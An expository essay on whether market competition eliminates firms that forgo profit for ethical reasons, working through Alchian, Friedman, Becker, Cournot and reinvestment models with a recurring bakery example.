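# When market competition eliminates firms that do not maximize profit

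## What the survival argument says

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that competition removes firms that do not maximize profit, or investors whose beliefs are wrong. Economists worked out the version about firms around 1950, during a dispute over whether real businessmen behave as textbooks describe. The argument was attractive because it did not require settling that dispute. If unprofitable conduct ruins firms, those still in business will be the profitable ones, whatever their owners intended.

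The early writers mostly had in mind owners who fail to maximize profit through error or ignorance, because they misjudge their costs or follow a rule of thumb without knowing why. If the hypothesis is right, it also applies to firms that give up profit on purpose because of scruples. A constrained firm is one whose owners forbid some lawful and profitable conduct for ethical reasons. They might refuse to deal with certain suppliers, or instruct the firm's AI systems not to press a confused customer into a purchase. Whether competition would eliminate such a firm, and how fast, depends on the mechanism involved.

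### Profit, entry and rent

An imaginary bakery has $500,000 of its owner's capital in it. In a year it sells $600,000 of bread, and its expenses, including flour, wages and wear on the ovens, come to $550,000. Its accounts show a profit of $50,000, or 10% of the capital. The owner could have earned 6%, or $30,000, in another business of similar risk. Economists call that 6% the normal return and count it as a cost, because an owner who can't expect to earn it has a reason to move the money elsewhere. They would therefore put the bakery's profit at $20,000.

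Competition is rivalry for the same customers, workers and capital, and its strength depends greatly on who can enter the market. Free entry means that new firms with equally good methods can join a market until no firm earns more than the normal return. Here the extra $20,000 attracts new bakeries, and the price of bread falls until the accounts show $30,000. Price then equals average cost, including the normal return. This can happen even where each firm has a little monopoly power because its regulars would pay somewhat more before going elsewhere. The encyclopedia article *Firm, Theory of The* credits Edward Chamberlin with noticing this in 1933.

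Some firms have an advantage that newcomers cannot copy. If the bakery stands at the entrance to a railway station and no other site is like it, the extra $20,000 can last for decades. This money is rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a firm or resource in its present use.

Suppose the owner refuses to buy the cheapest flour because of how its growers treat their workers, and this costs an extra $15,000 a year. The bakery at the station still makes $35,000, which is above the normal return. An ordinary bakery under free entry drops from $30,000 to $15,000, or 3% on its capital. It can still pay its bills and have money left over, but in the economist's sense it loses $15,000 a year because its capital could earn 6% elsewhere. The claim that firms that make losses disappear is much stronger when applied to this bakery than to a firm that cannot pay its bills, for which it is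 close to a truism.

### Alchian's argument

In the 1940s economists disputed marginal analysis, the textbook theory that a firm expands until one more unit of output would cost as much as it brings in. Robert Hall and Charles Hitch had reported in 1939 that businessmen instead set prices by a rule of thumb based on full costs. Richard Lester argued from such evidence that the theory was wrong, while Fritz Machlup defended it by replying that businessmen did think in marginal terms. Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought both positions irrelevant. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, traces Alchian's impatience partly to his work for RAND, a military research organization, where he tested the standard formulas for forecasting the labour needed to build aeroplanes. The forecasts for a run of 1,000 planes were off by 25% on average,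 so a manufacturer relying on them could hardly know which plan would be most profitable.

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) opens with an attack on the phrase "maximize profit". When the future is uncertain, each action has a spread of possible profits rather than a single one, and the spreads of different actions overlap. To put numbers on his example, one plan might yield anything from a loss of $20,000 to a gain of $40,000, with an average of $10,000, while another yields between $4,000 and $8,000, with an average of $6,000. Alchian, following the economist Gerhard Tintner, called it nonsensical to ask which of these is the maximum. An owner may prefer one plan, but the preference comes from that owner's attitude to risk, which an instruction to maximize profit does not supply. Anybody can see afterwards which plan earned more, but by then it is too late to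 guide the choice.

When profits are uncertain, a firm could choose the plan with the highest average profit. Alchian thought this begged the question because it ignores how widely the possible profits vary. Later theorists have largely used the average anyway. They define profit maximization as choosing the actions with the highest expected discounted profit, where "expected" means averaged over possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood, and "discounted" means that later profits count for less. This definition makes the hypothesis precise enough to test, but the firm with the highest average profit may not be the one most likely to survive.

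Alchian replaced the assumption that owners maximize profit with a process of selection. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability," he wrote. Firms survive if they make profits, whether through calculation, habit or a lucky guess, and disappear if they make losses. A firm has to do better than its actual competitors, not an ideal one that nobody has founded. Alchian compared this to a race, which somebody wins "even if all the competitors loaf."

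His best-known illustration removes foresight altogether. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago, each choosing a road at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can say with confidence who will still be driving later on, though no traveller chose sensibly. Observers may call the survivors wise. If someone then moves the petrol to a different road, a new pattern of traffic appears, and again no driver has changed course. The example still does service in popular accounts of Alchian's work, among them the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023). (Alchian added a coin-tossing example to show that even very long survival can be luck.)

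The petrol example is vivid, but it makes selection look harsher than it has to be. A driver on the wrong road finds no petrol and stops. The baker who buys expensive flour is more like a driver on the right road in a heavy car, who uses more petrol per mile but can still refill at every station. The example therefore doesn't imply that the baker goes out of business.

Alchian wanted to use the filter to make predictions, and his example was a rise in wages. Suppose every businessman truthfully says that he does not adjust his workforce when wages go up. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital now have lower costs and a better chance of survival. After a while the average firm uses less labour, as the textbook predicts, although no firm has changed anything. Lester's questionnaires could not have detected this, because the prediction concerns the make-up of the surviving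 population.

Alchian then brought purposeful behavior back into his account. Owners copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which is how he explained customary mark-ups and "proper" advertising budgets. Some copy badly and stumble on something better. He proposed imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. He doubted that trial and error would lead a firm to the best policy. He compared the firm to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down first to reach the top of the mound. When conditions keep changing, a firm also cannot compare this year's experiment with last year's.

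### From "good enough" to "the best"

Stephen Enke, a colleague who had urged Alchian to write up the argument, drew a stronger conclusion in 1951. He argued that when firms compete actively, the only ones that survive in the long run are those that "have managed, almost or completely, to optimize their position", whether by luck or by skill. Blume and Easley quote this passage in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) and note that Enke limited his claim to competitive industries, excluding isolated monopolies.

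A bread market illustrates how Alchian's test for survival, positive profit, can turn into Enke's, maximum profit. Suppose the best bakeries can make a loaf for $3.00, including a normal return, and a less efficient one needs $3.10. While bread sells for $3.50, both pass Alchian's test. Free entry then pushes the price down to $3.00, and only bakeries with the lowest cost anyone has achieved still earn a normal return. Positive profit and maximum profit are now the same thing, or nearly so. This result requires that somebody has already found the $3.00 method (otherwise the price would have stopped at $3.10) and that newcomers can use it. Enke's "almost" also matters, since a bakery with costs of $3.01 might survive for a very long time.

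*Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing* (Garcia Gojon, 2023), a student conference paper, models a market with two firms that choose their inputs and outputs at random and no third firm that can enter. If a firm makes a loss, a new one replaces it and chooses at random again, while a firm that at least breaks even repeats its choice forever. Both firms end up at maximum profit only about one time in six. In the remaining cases they settle for adequate choices, because no third firm can come in and undercut them. The model is very simple, and the exact fraction depends on its setup, but it isolates the role of entry, which Enke added to the argument.

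Market power poses a different problem for the stronger conclusion. Schaffer points out in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm large enough to affect its rivals can sometimes outlast them by acting spitefully. If a price war costs the firm $1 million and each profit-maximizing rival $3 million, the firm has failed to maximize its profit but has improved its relative position. This follows from Alchian's race, since a runner can also win by tripping the others.

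Milton Friedman, who had refereed Alchian's paper, gave the argument its most famous form in a 1953 essay on method. He asked whether economists may assume something false about businessmen. An expert billiard player, he said, makes shots as if he knew the geometry and could work it out instantly, and we can predict his shots by assuming this even though he does no mathematics. He argued that firms likewise behave as if they were maximizing their expected returns with full knowledge of costs and demand. Friedman offered selection as one reason to believe this. A business that happens to act as the assumption describes prospers and gains resources to expand, while one that does not gradually loses resources and can continue only if outsiders supply more. He gave more weight to a second reason, that economists had used the assumption countless times without its predictions failing.

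Friedman wanted to predict how markets behave, which limits what we can conclude from his argument about a single firm. An economist who wants to predict the price of bread needs most of the output to come from firms that roughly maximize profit. A few small firms that don't maximize make no difference to the prediction, and it matters little if they take thirty years to fail. But if one of them is a constrained firm, its owner cares very much how long it can survive. Friedman's clause about outside resources also deserves more attention than he gave it. He mentioned it as an exception, but firms do have backers, and some backers care about things other than returns.

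### Two critics

Economists soon used "the Alchian thesis", or the Alchian–Friedman argument, to mean that natural selection produces profit-maximizing firms. Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, argues that Alchian had carefully and clearly rejected that thesis, and that the profession took Friedman's reading of him at face value. Alchian's text mostly supports Kay. Alchian calls perfect competition, which would make positive and maximum profits coincide, a "very implausible" assumption, and he warns that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in expecting firms to converge on the best action. Levallois thinks that Kay overstates the gap between Alchian and the thesis, because the statistical reasoning in Alchian's paper still implies that an industry moves towards a population of maximizers. Alchian did write that survival conditions may push the surviving firms "toward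 the unknowable optimum", which supports Levallois. But firms can be pushed towards the optimum without reaching it, so Kay seems to be right that Alchian rejected the strong thesis. The difference matters in practice because a tendency towards higher profit can leave many less profitable firms in business at any given moment.

Edith Penrose, later known for her theory of how firms grow, had criticized the argument on other grounds in 1952. She objected that Alchian had not made clear what in a firm passes on traits as genes do in animals, and that the comparison with nature leaves out the people who run firms and their motives. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, notes that later readers overlooked a political worry in her paper, that talk of natural selection gives the growth of big firms an aura of "naturalness" and turns attention away from ethics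 and public policy. In a 1953 rejoinder she added, in Garcia Gojon's summary, that the theory assumes intense competition, which there is no reason to expect if firms act at random. She became friendlier to evolutionary economics late in life.

Alchian answered that "the theory I presented stands independently of the biological analogy", which he had included only to help readers. This answers the complaint about analogies but not the point about heredity. If each of a hundred bakeries tosses a coin every January to choose between cheap and expensive flour, and a few of those that chose expensive flour close every December, about half of the survivors will still choose expensive flour the next January. The closures remove bakeries every year without making the practice any rarer. The travellers from Chicago avoid this problem only because Alchian had them stay on the road they first chose.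 Sidney Winter, who took up the question in his 1964 dissertation, therefore insisted on separating a firm's actions from the rules that produce them, since selection can work on a rule only if the rule lasts.

### What later work tests

Friedman's formulation combines two claims that later economists separated. Blume and Easley (2002) state both in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*. The first, which decides whether a constrained firm survives, is that market forces weed out firms that do not maximize profit. The second is that the market in the long run behaves as conventional theory describes it, as if only maximizers had ever existed. Neither claim implies the other. Tjalling Koopmans doubted as early as 1957 that the second follows from the first, and Blume and Easley built models in which non-maximizers disappear but prices never settle where conventional theory predicts.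 The second can also hold when the first fails. If constrained bakeries sell 2% of the bread and survive on the rent from good locations, the price may be exactly what it would be without them.

The survival argument covers several processes that could eliminate firms that do not maximize profit. The simplest is that a firm cannot cover its costs and closes. Another works through retained earnings, the profit that a firm reinvests instead of paying out to its owners. A baker who makes 3% can reinvest less than a rival who makes 6%, so the baker's share of a growing market shrinks even if the bakery never closes. "Survival" therefore has two meanings. A single firm survives if it never runs out of capital, while a type of firm, or an investor, survives if its share of the market or of total wealth does not shrink to zero. The baker could survive in the first sense while bakers of that type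 fail to survive in the second. Firms may also go bankrupt, and that risk depends on their reserves and how much their results swing, as well as on their average profit. Lenders and shareholders may refuse to fund a firm that promises them less. Finally, competition may push the owners to drop the rule that limits their profit, in which case the firm survives without it.

Exit, reinvestment, bankruptcy and funding can make a type of conduct rarer only if firms differ in their conduct. Blume and Easley (2007) observe that if no firm maximizes profit, no profit-maximizing firm can be selected. By the same logic, if every firm in an industry keeps to the same ethical limit, competition cannot select against that limit until a firm enters that does not keep to it. The conduct must also affect results enough to outweigh ordinary good and bad luck. Competition does not weed out a limit that costs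 nothing or that customers pay extra for. Finally, the rule behind the conduct has to persist, and Penrose identified this as the argument's weak point. Her objection gives a constrained firm little protection. A limit that the owners have written down and built into the instructions of every AI system the firm runs can last far longer than most business habits. That gives competition time to select against it, which it would not have with a baker who makes decisions by tossing a coin.

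## When higher costs force a firm out

Under free entry, even a small extra cost is enough to force out a constrained firm if its rivals do not share that cost. In the market where entry pushed the price of bread from $3.50 down to $3.00, a baker whose scruples add ten cents to the cost of every loaf loses ten cents on each one, even if every loaf sells. Raising the price doesn't help, because customers can buy the same bread next door for $3.00. The price depends on what other bakeries spend, so the baker could pass on the ten cents only if they all had to pay it too, as happens when flour becomes more expensive for everyone.

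Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, proved a version of this result for firms that use no judgement. One firm enters in each period, whether or not entry is profitable. It picks its output at random, never changes it, and leaves once its losses have used up all its past profit. The newcomers differ in their costs and in how much customers will pay for their product. If each firm is tiny compared with the market and entry costs very little, the eventual survivors are almost certainly firms that have close to the lowest costs and the most favourable demand, and that happen to produce the profit-maximizing amount. Mediocre choices lasted in Garcia Gojon's two-firm model because no third firm could enter, but in Luo's model new firms keep entering and drive them out. Luo proved only that this holds after some date, which could be five years away or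 five hundred.

### Where the conditions fail

Entering a market usually costs money. Suppose opening a bakery requires spending $100,000 on permits and fittings that can't be resold. At 6%, that money would earn $6,000 a year elsewhere, so people open a bakery only if they expect it to earn at least $6,000 a year above the normal return on the rest of their capital. Existing bakeries can therefore earn up to that much extra without attracting new competitors, and an owner whose scruple costs less than this extra profit still earns a normal return.

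Lower-cost firms already in the market can force out higher-cost ones by expanding, even if no new firms enter. *Race and Gender in the Labor Market* (Altonji and Blank, 2021) treats constant returns to scale as a possible substitute for free entry. Constant returns mean that doubling all inputs doubles output, so a firm's average cost does not rise as it grows, and one low-cost bakery could in principle supply the whole town. If its average cost does rise, perhaps because one manager can't watch six shops, the town still needs bread from higher-cost bakeries, and the price has to stay high enough to keep them open.

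A scarce location or skill protects a constrained firm only if it belongs to the firm's owner. The bakery at the station earned an extra $20,000 a year from its site, which more than covered the $15,000 cost of its flour policy. But if a landlord owns the site, other bakers will offer up to $20,000 a year extra for the lease, and the landlord will eventually ask the present tenant for the same. The tenant is then no better off than a baker with the same flour policy on a side street. Much the same happens when the scarce skill belongs to an employee whom rivals can hire away.

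A well-known brand has the same effect as a good site, except that rivals can eventually build their own brands. Customers may also pay for the constraint itself. In Luo's model, survival depends on the ratio of a firm's average cost to the price its keenest customers would pay if no other firm were selling. A constraint that raises costs by 5% therefore doesn't make survival harder if it also raises that price by 5%. Other bakers can then adopt the same constraint for profit, and under free entry the premium on the better loaf falls until it just covers the extra ten cents. Both kinds of bakery survive. Customers must be able to tell the loaves apart, however, which is harder when the difference is the working conditions of wheat growers than when it is an ingredient such as raisins.

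### Losing money and earning less than one could

The baker in the side street, with no special site and no premium, still made an accounting profit of $15,000, half the normal return. The bakery can stay open because the normal return is not a bill the baker has to pay. If the better flour cost an extra $40,000 a year instead of $15,000, the bakery would pay out $10,000 a year more than it took in, and savings of $50,000 would cover the shortfall for five years.

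An owner who has little capital in the business has a smaller cushion. A design agency with $50,000 of capital needs only $3,000 a year for a normal return of 6%, so a scruple costing $15,000 would leave it $12,000 short every year. The baker would also have no cushion if the $500,000 in the bakery were borrowed at 6%, because the interest would be $30,000 a year and the bakery would have only $15,000 to pay it.

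An owner who can pay the bills still bears an opportunity cost, which is the income the best alternative would have brought. Someone without scruples could make $30,000 a year from the side-street bakery and, at a normal return of 6%, would pay $500,000 for it. The owner could sell the bakery, invest that money elsewhere and receive $30,000 a year instead of $15,000. The bakery at the station, if the baker owns the site, would sell for about $833,000 to a buyer who expects to make $50,000 a year there. Its owner makes $35,000, so keeping it also costs $15,000 a year. The scruples cost the same at both sites, but the owner at the station can bear that cost and still earn a normal return on the original capital.

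### An employer who pays for a taste

Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) contains the standard model of an owner who accepts lower profits for a non-financial reason. Becker asked what happens when white employers dislike employing black workers and will give up money to avoid it. Morally, this has nothing in common with refusing to profit from the mistreatment of farm workers, but in both cases the owner turns down the cheaper option, so the same question arises of whether the firm can survive.

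*Prejudice and The Economics of Discrimination* (Charles and Guryan, 2007) sets out the usual simplified form of the model, in which black and white workers are equally productive and an employer's satisfaction equals profit minus an amount *d* for each black worker employed. The employer therefore acts as if a black worker's wage were *d* higher than it is. Suppose that white workers earn $20 an hour and black workers $17. An employer with a *d* of $1 compares $20 with $18 and hires black workers, while one with a *d* of $5 compares $20 with $22 and hires white workers. If each has ten employees who work 2,000 hours a year, the second employer's prejudice costs that employer $60,000 a year in personal income.

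Kenneth Arrow objected in 1972 that the prejudiced employer should not last. The unprejudiced employer earns more and can expand, and under perfect competition capital moves freely to wherever it earns most. In the long run, prejudiced employers disappear and so does the wage gap. The theory, Arrow wrote, "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain." But on Becker's account, as summarized by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS 1999), discriminating employers can last indefinitely only where competition in the product market is weak.

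In Arrow's argument, competition does more to close the wage gap than to force out prejudiced employers. When firms that hire black workers expand, they bid up black workers' wages. Lang and Lehmann (2011), in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, point out that with enough unprejudiced employers the gap falls to zero. Any prejudiced employers still in business then hire only white workers, at no extra cost. Refusing to buy flour from growers who mistreat their workers could stop costing a baker money in the same way. If those growers can produce only a limited amount, less scrupulous bakers will bid up the price until the growers' flour is no cheaper than any other. But if the mistreatment makes every additional sack cheaper to grow, supply expands, the discount lasts and the price of bread falls accordingly. Most of the conduct that ethical rules forbid probably lowers costs in this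 second way.

The argument also depends on newcomers being able to break with local practice unharmed. Lang and Lehmann note that people in the United States often enforced discrimination with violence, and that a custom backed by sanctions can persist even when breaking it would be profitable.

*Prejudice and the Economics of Discrimination* (Charles and Guryan 2006), an earlier draft of their paper, sets out when an owner whose scruple keeps costing money will close the firm. The owner closes if profit, minus the money value of whatever is distasteful about running the firm, is no more than the best alternative would provide. Free entry pushes an ordinary firm's profit down to exactly that amount. This leaves nothing to cover the cost of a taste, so on Becker's assumptions an owner whose taste costs anything leaves the market.

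This conclusion depends on the sort of taste the employer has. Becker's employer wants to avoid something, and closing the firm avoids it completely. In a 1982 model by Goldberg, which Charles and Guryan describe, the employer instead enjoys employing white workers and pays for the enjoyment out of the return on capital or on the employer's own labour. This differs from other consumption only in that no separate market sells it, so the employer has to keep the firm to have it. Similarly, a baker who only wants no part in the mistreatment of farm workers can sell the bakery and have $30,000 a year. But if the baker wants to run a bakery that uses flour produced without that mistreatment, selling would defeat the purpose. Keeping the bakery costs the baker $15,000 a year, which is no more likely to force the baker out of business than spending the same amount on a hobby.

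Even the baker who only wants to avoid using the cheap flour himself may have a reason to stay in business. Charles and Guryan criticize earlier work for assuming that an employer's prejudice disappears when he closes his firm and takes a job. If he keeps his prejudice, he has to consider who his new colleagues would be, and he may prefer to stay in business even if he earns less. Likewise, a baker whose only alternative is a job in a bakery that uses the cheap flour would still be using it after he closed his own. This reason to stay is stronger for owners who depend on their trade than for those who mainly supply capital, since an investor can usually find something harmless to invest in.

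### Two firms

So far no firm has been large enough to affect the price. Suppose instead that only two firms sell a product and that its price equals 100 minus their total output. Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most profit, taking the other's output as given. Economists call this Cournot competition, after Augustin Cournot, who described it in 1838.

The first firm can make a unit for 10, while the second firm's scruples raise its cost to 13. If the second firm makes 28 units, the first earns (100 − 28 − *q* − 10) × *q*, or (62 − *q*) × *q*, by making *q* units. Its profit is highest at 31 units. If the first firm makes 31 units, the second earns (56 − *q*) × *q*, which is highest at 28. Neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output, so the price settles at 41, and the first firm earns 961 while the second earns 784.

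If both had unit costs of 10, each would make 30 units and earn 900. A cost disadvantage of 30% therefore lowers the scrupulous firm's profit by 116, or about 13%, and raises its rival's by 61. The scrupulous firm could stay in the market at any unit cost below 55, the price its rival would charge as a monopolist.

More rivals reduce this protection. Against nine firms with unit costs of 10, the scrupulous firm faces a price of about 18.5 and makes a profit of about 30. With twenty-nine such rivals, the price falls to 13 and the firm makes no profit.

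These figures leave out overheads, which make a large difference if entry is free. If every firm has an overhead of 100, the market has room for eight firms with unit costs of 10, which would just break even at a price of 20. If one of the eight has a unit cost of 13, it loses about 46 while each of the others makes about 7. Having few rivals is not enough to protect a firm, because a market may have few firms only because overheads are high, and free entry will then have removed the profit that a constrained firm would need. The two-firm example assumes that something else, such as a patent or a licence, keeps newcomers out.

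A monopolist has even more protection. *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit* (Leoni, 2008) models a monopolist that buys contracts for future inputs based on mistaken beliefs. The mistakes reduce its profit, but profit stays above zero in the long run unless the beliefs are infinitely bad by Leoni's measure. If rivals enter and compete as in Cournot's model, and at least one of them forecasts accurately while the former monopolist does not, the former monopolist's profit shrinks towards zero. This is much harsher than the outcome with 961 and 784, because that two-firm example covers only one year, while Leoni's firms buy their inputs out of retained earnings, so a bad year leaves them less to invest in the next.

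### When harming a rival pays

Market power can protect a firm that does not maximize profit, but it also gives firms a way to harm each other. In the two-firm market, Schaffer's spiteful firm can outlast its rival. Both firms have unit costs of 10, make 30 units and earn 900 before overheads. If the spiteful firm expands to 40 units, the price drops from 40 to 30, and it earns 800 while its rival earns 600. With overheads of 700 each, the spiteful firm makes 100 a year and the rival loses 100. The rival's best response is to cut its output to 25, but that raises its earnings only to 625, still less than its overheads, and lifts the spiteful firm's to 1,000. With overheads of 500, both firms cover their costs whether the rival stays at 30 units or cuts back to 25. If it stays at 30, the spiteful firm makes 100 a year less than it did before expanding.

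A constrained firm is easier for a rival to drive out. If the lower-cost firm produces 31 units and the scrupulous firm 28, the lower-cost firm can expand by ten units, which reduces its own profit by 100 and the scrupulous firm's by 280. The scrupulous firm could retaliate by expanding its own output, unless its scruples also rule that out.

Firms can also arrive at such behavior without any spite. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) models firms with identical costs that copy the output of whichever firm made the most profit and occasionally try something else. The difference in profit between two such firms is the margin on each unit multiplied by the difference in their outputs. While the price is above cost, the firm with the larger output earns more, so copying pushes output up. If the price falls below cost, the smaller firm loses less, so copying pushes output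 down. In the example, both firms end up making 45 units at a price of 10, and neither makes a profit. Economists call this the Walrasian outcome, which is what perfect competition would produce. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the result to other kinds of rivalry, including the use of common resources.

At a price of 10, a firm with a unit cost of 13 would lose 3 on every unit it sold, so imitation could destroy the protection that a market with two firms seemed to offer. Theory does not settle whether it would. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, proved that even the slightest difference in costs overturns Vega-Redondo's result. When all firms produce the same amount, the firm with the lowest cost earns the most, and it still does if it slightly raises or lowers its output. The others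 therefore copy its output, and any common level of output will occur some of the time. In the same researchers' experiments, however, the Walrasian outcome predicted the results well. Other experiments, by Friedman, Huck and colleagues (a different Friedman), found that people tended to imitate at first but later stopped. A constrained firm with few rivals should probably not count on them to keep the price up.

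A firm's survival depends on its profit relative to its rivals' if the market can support only one of two firms, or if whoever controls the money closes the worst performer. Relative profit does not matter to the survival of a firm that covers its costs, answers to no outside investor and sells in a market that nobody else can enter. Under those conditions, the scrupulous firm in the example could earn 784 a year indefinitely alongside a rival that earns 961, as long as the rival does not use its extra profit to expand or lower its costs.

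## How reinvested profits shift market share

The firm that earned 784 a year beside a rival earning 961 loses market share once the rival expands with its extra profit. Friedman had this process in mind when he wrote that a profitable business gains resources to expand, but he did not work it out. Winter (1964) worked it out in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, a critique of Friedman. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes the essay as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which selection could favour maximizers. Winter (1971) followed it with a theorem about a competitive industry in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, where satisficing means settling for a result that is good enough.

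Winter and Richard Nelson later made the idea the basis of a book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). As Beker (2007) summarizes in *Retained Earnings Dynamic, Internal Promotions and Walrasian Equilibrium*, the book's central assumption is that a firm expands if it makes a profit, stays the same size if it breaks even, and contracts and looks for a new way of doing things if it makes a loss. Although no firm calculates how to maximize profit, the industry can still reach the textbook outcome, because every firm that isn't breaking even is growing, shrinking or searching.

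Blume and Easley point out that Nelson and Winter got their result by holding prices fixed and giving every firm access to the same technology. Under these assumptions, one rule of conduct earns the most every year, and the firms that follow it reinvest the most and end up dominating the market. But Nelson and Winter warned that the profit ranking of rules "may not be invariant with respect to market conditions". The growth of the most profitable firms can itself change prices, and with them the ranking. For example, if wages are low, bakeries with many staff may earn more than bakeries with many machines. As the bakeries with many staff multiply, their demand for workers raises wages until the bakeries with many machines earn more.

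### The arithmetic of market share

With fixed prices the process is easy to calculate. Take the side-street baker who makes 3% on capital and a rival who makes 6%. Each starts with $500,000 and reinvests everything. After a year they have $515,000 and $530,000, so the baker's capital is 97.2% of the rival's. After another year it is 97.2% of 97.2%, and so on. Repeated multiplication becomes repeated subtraction if we take logarithms:

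ln(baker's capital ÷ rival's capital) after *t* years = its value at the start − *g* × *t*

Here *g* is exactly the difference between the two growth rates if growth is continuous. With yearly compounding, growth rates of 6% and 3% give a *g* of 0.0287 instead of 0.03. If each dollar of capital produces the same amount of bread, the ratio of capitals is also the ratio of market shares.

A firm with 50% of the market is as big as all its rivals together, so the ratio of its size to theirs is 1. At 10% of the market, the ratio is 1/9. For the firm's share to fall from 50% to 10%, the logarithm of this ratio has to fall by ln 9, or about 2.2. Dividing 2.2 by the gap between the rivals' annual growth rate and the firm's gives the number of years this takes.

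| Gap in growth rates (percentage points a year) | Years to fall from 50% to 10% of the market | Years to fall from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 460 |
| 2 | 110 | 230 |
| 5 | 44 | 92 |
| 10 | 22 | 46 |
| 20 | 11 | 23 |

Each further tenfold drop in a firm's market share takes roughly the same time, so the starting share matters less than one might expect. At a gap of five points, a firm takes about 46 years to fall from 2% to 0.2%.

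With a gap of three points, our baker falls to a 10% market share after about 77 years. By then the bakery has $4.8 million of capital, nearly ten times what it started with, and the rival has $43 million. The market share of bakers like this one is heading toward zero, even though this bakery has never had a bad year. The owner has succeeded if the goal was to run a decent bakery and pass it on to the grandchildren, but has mostly failed if it was to change how the country's wheat growers treat their workers, because more than nine loaves in ten now come from the competitor.

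The bakery does so well only because demand has grown enough for all that bread to sell at an unchanged price. In a market that doesn't grow, the rival's new ovens lower the price and everyone's return, until the rival earns just enough to cover what its owner takes out and stops growing. If the bakery's growth rate is still three points lower, it shrinks by 3% a year, loses half its capital in 23 years, and can eventually close.

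A firm's growth rate is its return on capital multiplied by the fraction of profit that its owner reinvests. If both bakers spend half of their profit on themselves, a three-point gap between their yearly returns becomes a growth gap of one and a half points, and the fall to 10% takes about 150 years. If both spend all of it, their market shares don't change. The formula assumes that firms don't become less efficient as they grow.

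Nelson and Winter's warning also applies to the gap, which may not stay the same for 77 years. If the supply of cheap flour is limited, for instance, its price rises as rival bakers expand, so refusing to use it costs scrupulous bakers less and less. If the gap closes by the time they hold 10% of the market, their share stops falling there, and the table's last column never applies. To tell whether this happens, the analysis has to let prices respond to what firms do.

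### Patience can make up for lower profit

In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, each owner has one firm and chooses how much to reinvest in it. Owners can carry money into the next period only by leaving it in their firm, and there are no loans or outside shareholders. The firm buys inputs and sells the output a period later, and the owner divides the revenue between personal spending and new inputs. Ruling out outside funding is extreme but not absurd. Beker quotes the economists Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale, who found that retained earnings were the most important source of funds for firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, though not in Japan.

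Which owners survive depends on two numbers. One is the discount factor, *β*, which is below one and measures how much a person values next period relative to this one. Patient owners have a higher *β* and save more. The other is the marginal return on investment, *R*, which is the revenue next period from investing one more dollar in the firm. *R* includes the dollar itself, so a return of 9% is an *R* of 1.09.

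Blume and Easley's Theorem 3.1 compares any two owners. In each period, divide the second owner's *βR* by the first owner's, and multiply together the results for all periods so far. If this product shrinks towards zero as time passes, the second owner's share of all retained earnings shrinks towards zero too:

if (*β*₂*R*₂ ÷ *β*₁*R*₁) in period 1 × the same ratio in period 2 × … → 0, then owner 2's share → 0

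The proof starts from a household's choice between spending and saving. An owner who plans well is indifferent, at the margin, between spending a dollar now and leaving it in the firm to spend *R* dollars next period, discounted by *β*. So the value of an extra dollar of spending today equals *βR* times its value next period. When *βR* is high, an extra dollar matters less to the owner over time, which means the owner plans to get richer. Dividing one owner's condition by the other's and multiplying the resulting ratios across periods gives the product in the theorem.

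If the product goes to zero, an extra dollar must become infinitely more valuable to the second owner than to the first. The first owner cannot become infinitely rich, because the economy's limited inputs limit its output. The second owner's consumption must therefore fall towards zero. The capital of that owner's firm must also fall towards zero, because an owner who kept a sizeable amount of capital while consuming almost nothing could do better by spending it. Blume and Easley observe that the losing owner chooses this path, because spending more early and having little left later is the best plan given the firm's returns and the owner's impatience.

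Owners' attitudes to risk, and how quickly they tire of luxuries, have no effect on which firms survive. Profit matters only in combination with patience. Suppose one firm returns 10% and its owner reinvests 80% of the profit, while another returns 9% and its owner reinvests 90%. The first grows by 8.0% a year and the second by 8.1%. If each starts with $100 of capital, the first owner has $110 at the end of the year and takes out $2, leaving 98.2% of the revenue in the firm. The second has $109 and takes out 90 cents, leaving 99.2%. With the preferences in Blume and Easley's examples, these fractions are the owners' discount factors (*β*), so *βR* is 1.080 for the first and 1.081 for the second. Although the first firm is more profitable, its market share shrinks toward zero because it grows more slowly.

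The shift would be slow, though. At a gap of a tenth of a percentage point, the more profitable firm would take almost 2,400 years to fall from half of the market to a tenth. The theorem gives the direction in which shares move in the very long run, but the movement can be too slow to matter to anyone alive now.

Patience can also offset only a limited gap in returns. A discount factor must be below one, so even the most patient scrupulous owner can leave only nearly everything in the firm. If the rival's discount factor is 0.96 and its dollar returns $1.06, the scrupulous owner needs a return of more than 0.96 × $1.06, or about $1.02, to grow as fast. Extreme patience could make up for a return gap of about four points here, but not ten. If the rival is just as patient, patience cannot make up for any gap.

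The model does not link an owner's scruples to patience. Blume and Easley note only that if decision rules and discount factors are correlated, patience can compensate for an inferior rule. A family firm might take a long view of both its money and its reputation, but another owner might just as easily give most of the profit to charity, which the theorem treats as spending.

### Equal patience

When two firms' owners are equally patient, whether one firm displaces the other depends on their returns. Blume and Easley show that a profit maximizer displaces another firm if that firm never earns a higher return in the same circumstances and infinitely often earns a return lower by at least some fixed percentage. They assume that the other firm does not become more and more profitable per dollar as it grows. "Maximizing" here means getting the most revenue from the money the firm has, since it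 can't borrow more.

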